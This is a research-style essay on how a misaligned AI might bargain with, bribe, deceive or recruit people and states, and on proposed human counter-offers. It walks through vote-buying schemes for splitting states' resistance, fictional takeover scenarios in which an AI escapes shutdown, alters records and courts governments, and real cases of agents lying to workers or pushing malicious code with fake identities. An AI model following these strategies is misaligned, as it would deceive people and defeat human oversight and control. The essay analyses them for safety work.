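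Taxes gave conquered people some protection. Around 1230, some Mongols proposed clearing the farmers from northern China and turning the land into pasture. Yelü Chucai, a Khitan adviser who had once served the Jurchens, persuaded the Great Khan Ögedei that the farmers would be worth more alive because they could pay large amounts of silver, silk and grain in taxes every year. An adviser could make the same argument to an AI only while it needed human workers. Robots that could build and repair one another would remove that need, though an AI might still spare people for other reasons.

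Even in Bengal, the East India Company's dependence on taxpayers gave them little protection. During the famine of 1769 and 1770, the Company went on collecting most of its revenue while a large part of the population starved.

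## What a misaligned AI could offer to people and states

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so even bitter enemies can usually find a way to divide them that leaves each side better off than a war would. The political scientist James Fearon developed a theory of why wars happen anyway, and others have since used it to ask whether people and a misaligned AI could reach a deal. This work mostly treats humanity as one side of the bargain, but an AI could also make offers to one government, company or person at a time.

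### Why a deal usually beats a war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each state, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose state A would win with probability *p*, and a war would cost A and B the shares *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of what is at stake. Both prefer any deal that gives A a share between:

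*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states may still fight, one of which is private information. If both states expected certain victory, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. In this example, a deal is possible only while their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140 percent. They could try to correct each other's mistakes by talking, but each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can rely on what the other says.

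The other reason is a commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both sides agree on their chances of winning. Fearon also considers stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne, but finds this explanation weaker because the losing side could accept money or a concession elsewhere. Powell (2006) argues that these cases are really commitment problems.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the theory to AIs with roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually severe. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into a chance of winning a war, and there has never been such a war to learn from. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also put humanity's chance of victory at 100 percent. With the costs in Fearon's example, that would rule out a deal with any AI that put its own chance above 40 percent.

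The commitment problem arises because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger. Suppose there is $100 to divide this year and another $100 next year, and a war in either year costs each side $10. Humanity has a 70 percent chance of winning now but only 20 percent next year, and whoever wins now keeps both sums. For humanity, fighting now is worth 0.7 × $200 − $10, or $130. The AI could offer humanity the whole $100 this year to keep the peace, but it would have no reason to offer much more than $10 next year, because a war then would be worth only $10 to humanity. Peace is therefore worth about $110 to humanity, so it attacks. If the AI could also bind itself to pay $40 next year, humanity would get $140 and the AI $60, which is more than either could expect from fighting now.

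Some deals would shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepts an off switch is weaker in every later negotiation, and so are people who let an AI improve itself. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring them better, and giving AIs property and contract rights so that they gain more from peace. Goldstein also raises the possibility of giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, which would create a border for both sides to respect. Human enemies often limit their wars by sparing each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither, and their data centers may stand inside human cities.

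Goldstein leaves out AIs far stronger than humanity, because they would have little reason to bargain. Under Fearon's formula, an AI with a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and expected losses from fighting equal to 1 percent of the stakes, would accept only deals that left humanity at most 2 percent of the stakes.

### Offers to one state at a time

Goldstein expects this analysis to hold whether the AI side is one system, a swarm of copies or an alliance, because the structure of the game matters more than that of the players. But division among the humans can change the game. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a mob of twenty facing one man with six bullets. The mob could easily overpower him but will fail if its members cannot coordinate. An AI could use offers as well as threats to keep people from coordinating.

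*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes buy a group's decision for almost nothing if it can pay extra for decisive votes. In an example from an earlier version (Dal Bó, 2004), a developer wants three neighbors to sell their shared green space on terrible terms. The developer promises each neighbor a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that neighbor's vote is decisive. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer owes three pennies.

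The same method would work on states. Suppose 100 states would each lose 100 if an AI took power, and the AI needs 51 of them to stand aside. It promises each state that stands aside 101 if that state's choice proves decisive and 1 if it doesn't. The table shows what one state gets, depending on what the other 99 do.

| Other states that stand aside | If this state stands aside | If this state resists |
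|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 50 | −100 + 101 = 1 | 0 |
| 51 or more | −100 + 1 = −99 | −100 |

Standing aside leaves a state better off by 1 in every row, so all 100 states do it. The AI would still have taken power if any one of them had refused. It gives the states 100 in total, and they lose 10,000 from the takeover. It could give even less by offering 1 to each of only 52 states.

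The result depends on three assumptions:

- **The states believe the AI will pay.** This includes the 101 it would owe to any decisive state.
- **The states have no binding pact.** Talking is not enough, because a state that promised to resist would still gain 1 by breaking its promise. If a pact fined every state that stood aside 50, the AI would have to offer each of them more than 50.
- **No state objects to standing aside in itself.** If a government counted the shame or its voters' anger as a loss of 30 whatever the outcome, the AI would have to pay it more than 30.

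The AI must also be able to see what each state does and offer a bonus to a state whose choice is decisive. If it can offer only a flat payment for standing aside, it has to compensate 51 states in full. At 101 each, that costs 5,151, and the other 49 states lose 100 each without compensation.

The amount the AI must give up also depends on how many states it needs. The next table shows the minimum when offers are in whole units.

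| What it takes to stop the AI | States that must stand aside | Cost with a bonus for decisive states | Cost with flat offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state must resist | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| Half must resist | 51 | 52 | 5,151 |
| Any one state can stop it | 100 | 10,100 | 10,100 |

A weakest-link defense needs every state, so it is the easiest for a misaligned AI to undermine with offers, because the AI has to win over only one of them. A best-shot defense is the hardest to undermine this way, because any one state can stop the AI and it has to win over all of them. This is an argument for giving several states the means to disable a dangerous AI on their own, although each could then also attack a harmless project by mistake.

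Real states would lose different amounts under an AI's rule. An isolated dictator might see little difference between that and defeat by a neighbor, and so would accept a smaller offer from the AI than the leader of a rich democracy would.

The bonus is the hardest part of the offer to believe, because the AI would owe it only after taking power. The AI could instead pay 1 in advance and promise nothing more. A state would then stand aside if it saw less than a 1 percent chance that its choice would be decisive. If it thought each of the others was as likely to resist as to stand aside, that chance would be about 8 percent, and it would want a payment of about 8. If it thought most of the others had already accepted, it would settle for almost nothing, so the AI would have a good reason to spread rumors among governments that they had. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* describes how the American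 union leader Jimmy Hoffa apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury.

### The offers in takeover scenarios

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario set in 2027, people unknowingly help an AI called Agent-4. Agent-4 handles much of its American developer's computer security and expects the developer to discover that it is misaligned. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and they believe they succeeded on their own. In China it finds an ally in the leading Chinese AI, which later steers human experts toward doubting American evidence against Agent-4.

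Agent-4 approaches people openly only after the US president orders it shut down. It first publishes its parameters so that nobody can recall them, then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes that they should not fully trust it but argues that they should trust the United States even less, and it offers technology and weapons to put them on an equal footing. In return, it wants to run in their data centers, where it could reach their infrastructure and influence their leaders. Countries without a strong AI of their own have the most to gain by accepting.

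*AI 2027* describes the same danger from the American government's side. In the scenario, US intelligence agencies worry more about a foreign adversary sheltering an escaped AI and allying with it than about what the AI could do alone. Nobody knows how to prevent this, though officials and the leading developer agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers.

An AI might also help someone take power. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, explains how a small group with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize a state. It notes that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A general who wanted power might accept an AI's help with planning a coup, and most of the army would only have to not intervene.

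The table lists the main kinds of offer and how much the AI would have to reveal to make each one. These scenarios don't mention cures, but the table includes them because an AI good at medical research could plausibly offer them.

| Offer | Who might accept | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Freelancers, criminals, data center owners | Nothing, because the AI can pay through a company or pose as a person |
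| Victory over a rival | Governments, armies, companies | Nothing if they think the AI is their own tool, but an escaped AI must introduce itself |
| Office | Generals, ministers, party leaders | That the AI will help them take power, though not why |
| Cures | Patients, governments | Nothing if the AI supplies them as ordinary research, but its terms if it holds them back |
| Protection | States that fear a stronger rival | That the AI can act for itself and is willing to take their side |

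A misaligned AI can hire people cheaply if they don't know they are working for it. A freelancer who rents out servers to what looks like an ordinary company charges the usual price and has no sense of betraying anyone. But the AI can ask such people only for things that seem innocent. Larger requests, such as switching off a country's air defenses, would be hard to explain as harmless, so they would usually force the AI to reveal more.

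An AI that reveals itself can still lie about its aims. The leaders in the AI Futures Project's scenario know they are dealing with an escaped AI, but they don't know it is considering killing or disempowering everyone. Unlike the states in the bribery example, they may think they would lose nothing by accepting its offer.

These scenarios are fiction, written by people who take the danger of an AI takeover seriously. They help show which offers would make sense for an AI, but they are not evidence that governments would accept them.

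### Why the offers might fail

A misaligned AI would also have trouble making credible promises. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps its promises, and justifies this with the example of a large corporation that wants a good reputation because it will deal with legislatures for decades. An AI that could take permanent control would need its reputation only until it won. The Jurchens and the East India Company turned on their allies when they had much less to gain.

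An AI can avoid part of this problem by delivering its side of a deal first. A government can test a new missile or medicine before it gives the AI anything, and it keeps what it has received even if the AI later betrays it. But an AI that hands over too much in advance loses its leverage over the recipient. It also cannot provide safety in advance, and safety is probably what a frightened government would want most.

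The AI would also risk exposure. If each person or government it approached had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one did would be 40 percent after ten approaches and 93 percent after 52. An AI that still depended on its developer's hardware might not survive one report. Agent-4 avoids this by spreading copies of itself before it contacts anyone. After that, publicity could even help it, because according to Dal Bó the method works just as well when everyone can see the offers. An early report matters most because it gives states time to sign a binding pact or shut the AI down.

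Governments could also outbid the AI. Dal Bó finds that an outsider can no longer buy a decision for nothing once someone else bids against it. Offering a reward and an amnesty to anyone who reported an AI's approach would force the AI to pay more for silence, and the reward would cost little if few people claimed it. A state about to defect would be harder to outbid, since it might want something its rivals refuse to give, such as a weapon to use against them.

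### Whether AIs would be united

A misaligned AI might have to compete with other AIs making their own offers to people and states. *AI 2027* treats the many copies of Agent-4 as a single actor because they have far fewer internal factions than a human organization. In the scenario, individual copies do not mind being shut down, although the collective tries to preserve itself. Neither this scenario nor the attack on Hugging Face is much evidence about whether models from competing companies would unite.

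The AI Futures Project gives examples of both cooperation and conflict between AIs. In one, Agent-4 and the leading Chinese AI merge into a single system, with copies of both throughout the Chinese developer's work, so that neither can easily betray the other. Two states could not bind themselves so tightly. Division among AIs protects people only if they can tell which AI is honest, and the second example shows how hard that can be. When the US government has Agent-4 and a competitor's AI test each other, the competitor's AI correctly reports that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already altered its records, and it accuses the other AI in return. Human experts find the results ambiguous, though the president still orders Agent-4 shut down.

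In *AI 2027*, two rival AIs jointly build a successor that is supposed to serve both. *AI 2027 Response* doubts that rival AIs could merge so easily, because an AI's values are bound up with its whole network and may be very hard to extract and transfer. Each AI would therefore risk creating a successor that served neither. They might prefer to fight, or to agree on a gamble that eliminates one of them.

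Goldstein suggests making cooperation among AIs harder by giving them very different designs and tying each one closely to a particular country. This could work, but AIs with strong national loyalties might make rivalry between their countries more dangerous. It would also make a general peace between humans and AIs harder to negotiate, because AIs that cannot act together would, like humanity, have no one who could sign an agreement for all of them.

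### What people could offer an AI

People can make offers too, and a single company can pay an AI it runs without the rest of humanity joining in. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs that are still too weak to have much chance of taking over. In return, the AI could show how it deceives its developer, reveal security flaws and secret signals between AIs, and stop sabotaging safety research. The company would donate to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay there until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

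The proposal relies on the AI having poor alternatives. An early AI will probably soon be obsolete, and its successors may not share its goals. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance of getting what it wants by helping a later AI take over. Suppose also that helping people instead would reduce the risk of a takeover from 30 to 20 percent, and that people promise to give it a share of humanity's future resources if there is no takeover. If the AI thinks there is a 50 percent chance that they would keep the promise, it should accept any share above 2.5 percent, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 2.5 percent is 1 percent. At that share, people who kept the promise would give up 2 percent of those resources on average in exchange for cutting the risk by 10 percentage points.

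Redwood Research thinks people have an advantage over the later AI in competing for a deal with the early AI, because people already exist and can negotiate openly. The early AI could deal with its successor only covertly or by guessing what it would do.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests making AIs easier to pay by training them to value each additional dollar less than the one before. In its main example, an AI with wealth of *w* dollars has the utility:

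*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>

The AI's utility never rises above 1, however much wealth it gets, so controlling the universe is worth hardly more to it than having $1,000. The table shows the smallest whole-dollar offer that would keep such an AI from rebelling, assuming that a failed rebellion or a broken promise would leave it with nothing.

| Chance that a rebellion would succeed | Chance that people would pay | Offer needed |
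|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | $22 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 60% | 51% | No offer is enough |

A payment of $394 works out to a wage of about 10 cents a day. In the same situation, an AI that valued every dollar equally would want about 98 percent of the universe. Developers would not have to hit the target level of risk aversion exactly. An AI one ten-thousandth as risk-averse would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for the work of a very capable AI.

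The main limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that the AI must think people are more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed. The method therefore fails with an AI that is confident of winning, so Forethought wants to use it on earlier AIs, which could help make later ones safe. Training might also fail to instill the preference or have harmful side effects. Criminals or a hostile AI could try to outbid the developer, although Forethought expects a risk-averse AI to suspect that such an offer is a test.

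Most people would choose a safe and comfortable life over a small chance of great power, so a misaligned AI might win many of them over by promising only that kind of life, if they believed the promise.

There is little evidence that paying AIs changes what they do. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of deceiving them, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. When they offered a deal, the model took it more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to pass its objections on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The model may have wanted a hearing more than money, or may have responded only to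 the wording.

Payment could also encourage scheming. Transformer points out that if a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme to collect evidence to sell. An honest confession could leave the AI worse off, because the developer might retrain it or never release it. It is also unclear who the other party to a deal would be, since a promise made in one conversation may not bind the same model in a million others. Redwood Research's best answer is to train the model on documents about the deal, so that every copy learns its terms.

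The greatest obstacle may be that people lie to AIs so often. Developers test models in staged situations, so a model has good reason to think that a generous offer is another test. Lukas Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that developers attach a special tag to genuine offers, never use it falsely, and compensate AIs they have deceived in tests. This trust could be a weakest-link good. If an AI cannot tell which developers are careful, a single company that faked the tag to extract a confession could make it doubt every other company's offers.

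## People who already act on behalf of AI systems

AI agents have already hired shop workers and sent strangers false messages, and one chatbot's users campaigned to stop its developer from removing it, though no government has yet received an offer like Agent-4's. People help AIs for very different reasons, and the evidence is stronger for some cases than for others.

| Helper | Reason for helping | Knows that an AI is involved? | Evidence so far |
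|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Money | Sometimes | Good for small, legal tasks, thin for harmful ones |
| Deceived | Belief in a false story | Usually not | Good that agents try, weak that they succeed |
| Attached | Affection or habit | Yes | Good for one campaign, in 2025 |
| Convinced | Belief that AI should succeed humanity | Yes | Clear statements from a few people, little on how many agree |

### The paid

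RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for tasks that need a body. It reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Jobs have been much scarcer. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 listings visible on 20 February, which had room for 12,049 workers. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. One table in the paper gives the share of places filled as 0.8 percent, or about 100 workers, but a passage in the text implies about 295. Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no worker, so the public data cannot show how many tasks people did.

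Most of the clients were not AIs either. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 tasks advertised at the end of May, nearly all on RentAHuman. Labels on the site attributed 676 of them to humans and 72 to agents or bots. About half of the 779 tasks required physical action, and requesters had already canceled 404 of them. Two rival sites had almost no listings.

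*Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two paid tasks that people completed. One paid $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired the person holding it, although the client was a human artist. The other paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and someone did this even though the listing gave no reason for the task.

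Workers had no reliable way to find out who was hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of their 303 listings to channels meant for software. The site labeled all 99 posters "human", though a person may have been behind some of the listings. A WIRED reporter did know he was dealing with an agent. It offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He found the pestering unpleasant and earned nothing in two days on the site.

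Some listings were for dishonest work. One was for creating email accounts in bulk, and it drew 87 applications. Another client wanted someone to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews and daily meetings, and a related listing drew 72 applications. Applying is much easier than doing the job, and Mehta and Deshkumar think humans were behind much of the abuse. Still, a misaligned AI that posted the same listings would probably get similar applicants.

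A few experiments offer steadier jobs. Andon Labs, a research company, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and a three-year lease in San Francisco, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* counts three employees, one of them part-time. According to Good Morning America, Luna told applicants it was an AI if they asked but "didn't always lead with it". Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, so they depend on a human company that can overrule the agent.

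One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, because his manager was almost "a non-entity". When a worker performed badly, Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna recommended dismissal only after someone reminded it of its own rules, and that people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. The shop is good evidence that some people will take ordinary orders from an AI when a company is responsible for their wages.

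Others may be put off if they know an AI is involved. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, found that about a quarter fewer took part when told that AI would match them with employers than when told that a human would, or when not told who would. People may react differently to an AI boss than to AI in recruitment, but the result suggests that an AI looking for workers would have some reason to hide what it is.

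### The deceived

Before GPT-4's release in 2023, ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran an early test of whether a model could recruit a person. It gave GPT-4 a false name, money and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The model's task was to get a human's help with a website that required users to prove they were not robots. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the worker asked whether the client was a robot, the model replied that it had impaired vision, and the worker then helped. The researchers had chosen the goal and supplied the false identity, but the model invented the excuse.

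Agents went much further during the hacking tests at Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute had given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In the most serious case, according to the institute's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then used fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent other people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the code.

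The maintainer refused. Another member of the public suspected that the code was malicious and opened it on an isolated system built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. Most of the 17 actions by Mythos 5 came from one agent's sustained effort, so they are not 17 independent signs of a tendency to deceive. AISI is unsure when that agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also broke the rules in some runs with sound instructions.

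Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes experts who interpret the case differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the agents hacked because people had set them up to, and she worries more about people who deliberately misuse such agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, is more alarmed because models from several developers keep taking routes nobody authorized, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to stop this. Their dispute matters less to the question of who helps an AI, because a maintainer who approves bad code helps the agent just as much whether it was scheming or following a badly written instruction.

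On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California issued *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), which cites reports of agents "trying to trick humans into installing malicious software". It doesn't name an incident, but the description fits AISI's. The legislators called on frontier developers to agree on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify.

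People who fall for such a trick have not taken the AI's side, and many would stop as soon as they learned the truth. Deception therefore works best for a single act that nobody can undo, such as approving a piece of code, and poorly for a long partnership.

### The attached

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which many users found warmer than GPT-5. Users protested on Reddit and X under the slogan "keep4o". Some wanted a tool they had built their work around, while others described losing a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman said paying subscribers could have the model back, and within a week it was a standard option for them. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

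OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. Users protested again, but this time the company went ahead. The two outcomes suggest that attached users can delay a commercial decision when the company can easily bring the model back, and that their influence shrinks as other customers switch to other models.

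Nothing suggests that GPT-4o organized the campaign or aimed to survive. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' approval, and in April 2025 withdrew an update that made it flatter people too much. A model can therefore gain defenders as a side effect of being pleasant. A developer that had to withdraw a misaligned model people loved might face similar protests and have trouble convincing users of a danger they had never seen in their own conversations.

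*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) collects public posts by people who believed that a chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had revealed a lasting personality to them. These users published the personality's manifestos, called for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to awaken it in other conversations. This is the closest observed case to people knowingly working for what they took to be an AI's own wishes. The posts can't show how common this behavior is, or how much the chatbot was just repeating the user's own ideas.

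OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be 1.2 million people, based on the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month. Most of them presumably wanted company or comfort, which is very different from wanting to help an AI against anyone.

### The convinced

A few prominent technologists think AI should eventually take humanity's place. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's descendants, who would inherit the world. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, Google's co-founder Larry Page argued at a party in 2015 that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution. Elon Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first.

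Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, has given the view its most explicit defense. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. He set out his argument in four steps on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025:

1. Humanity has no government or shared view that decides how the world should be run.
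2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, and thinks people could take pride in it, as parents do in children who surpass them. The first step of his argument treats humanity's division as permanent. But rival states eradicated smallpox without a world government, and an agreement among the few countries that can build frontier AI would need less unity than he describes. Even if his argument were sound, it would not show that succession is good, so his case for welcoming it rests on the comparison with children. That comparison fits a misaligned AI poorly, because parents usually have some influence on their children's values.

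Other supporters of succession set conditions. Daniel Faggella, who writes about a "worthy successor", would hand the future only to an intelligence that was conscious and more morally valuable than humanity. He opposes the current race because it might produce something worthless. Someone with his views could become a determined opponent of an AI that seemed to fail these conditions, but an AI seeking that person's help could learn the conditions and claim to meet them.

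Pollsters have mostly asked about AI regulation and danger, rather than whether people want AI to replace humanity. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. Most of that 5 percent probably want better products or a lead over China, so the share who want AI to replace humanity may be even smaller. The poll doesn't measure the views of AI researchers, among whom support for replacing humanity could be more common and would matter more.

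### What persuasion experiments show

An AI that could change people's minds in conversation would not have to rely on those who already agreed with it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive version moved them by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had disagreed at the start. For some of the conversations, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

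Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Filling it with factual claims increased persuasion much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. An AI might therefore be able to influence a general or an official without knowing much about them, though people may hold their professional judgments more firmly than their opinions on a policy they have just read about.

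*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) had 1,242 participants take a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a person or a language model tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong one. When trying to mislead, the model cut accuracy by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for human persuaders who were paid to succeed. The AI got people to act against their own interests without their knowing it, so they count as people who were deceived.

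### Whether people do wrong when an AI is involved

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants earned more by reporting a higher die roll. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the roll themselves. Only 12 to 16 percent stayed honest when they could instead hand the reporting to a machine and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them profit from a lie without telling it or asking for it.

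Köbis and colleagues also compared how often people and language models carried out dishonest instructions. People told to cheat fully obeyed less than half the time, while the language models mostly complied. The people using machines in these studies did so for their own gain, not on a machine's behalf. But a company or ministry that wanted results without awkward questions might give an AI wide powers and a vague goal for the same reason. This would replace staff who sometimes refuse.

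In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) used die rolls to study the effect of advice. Participants cheated more after reading advice that encouraged cheating, and it made no difference whether a person or an AI had written it. Telling them that the author was an AI did not change this. Advice to be honest had no effect. Participants kept the extra money they made by cheating, so the advice may only have given them an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

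People seem less likely to follow orders from an AI than from a person. *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports the finding in its title from four experiments with 1,701 people. In a study by Cormier and colleagues (2013), a robot or a human told volunteers to keep renaming computer files for 80 minutes. Forty-six percent of those instructed by the robot stayed to the end, compared with 86 percent of those instructed by the human.

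Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) got a more worrying result in a version of Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiments. A humanoid robot ordered 20 volunteers to press a series of ten buttons that supposedly gave another person stronger and stronger electric shocks, and a human experimenter gave another 20 the same orders. In both groups, 90 percent pressed every button. The groups were small. The volunteers also knew that a university had set up the session, so they may have been obeying the scientists behind the robot or trusting them to prevent real harm.

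None of these experiments asked people to help an AI gain power over others for its own ends. The file-renaming task was dull but harmless, the die-roll task cost only the researchers money, and the robot seemed to be working for a university. People readily take small, legal tasks from software, and some will do something mildly wrong on its advice. Almost nothing is known about how many would knowingly side with an AI against other people.

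Even a large experiment could not rule out that an AI would find the few helpers it might need. Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people were asked to help an AI and all refused. The true share of willing people could still be 0.3 percent, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would include no willing people about 5 percent of the time. In a country with 50 million adults, 0.3 percent is 150,000 people. Most of them could do little for an AI, but one data center manager or general could do a great deal, and people in such positions are the hardest to recruit for an experiment.
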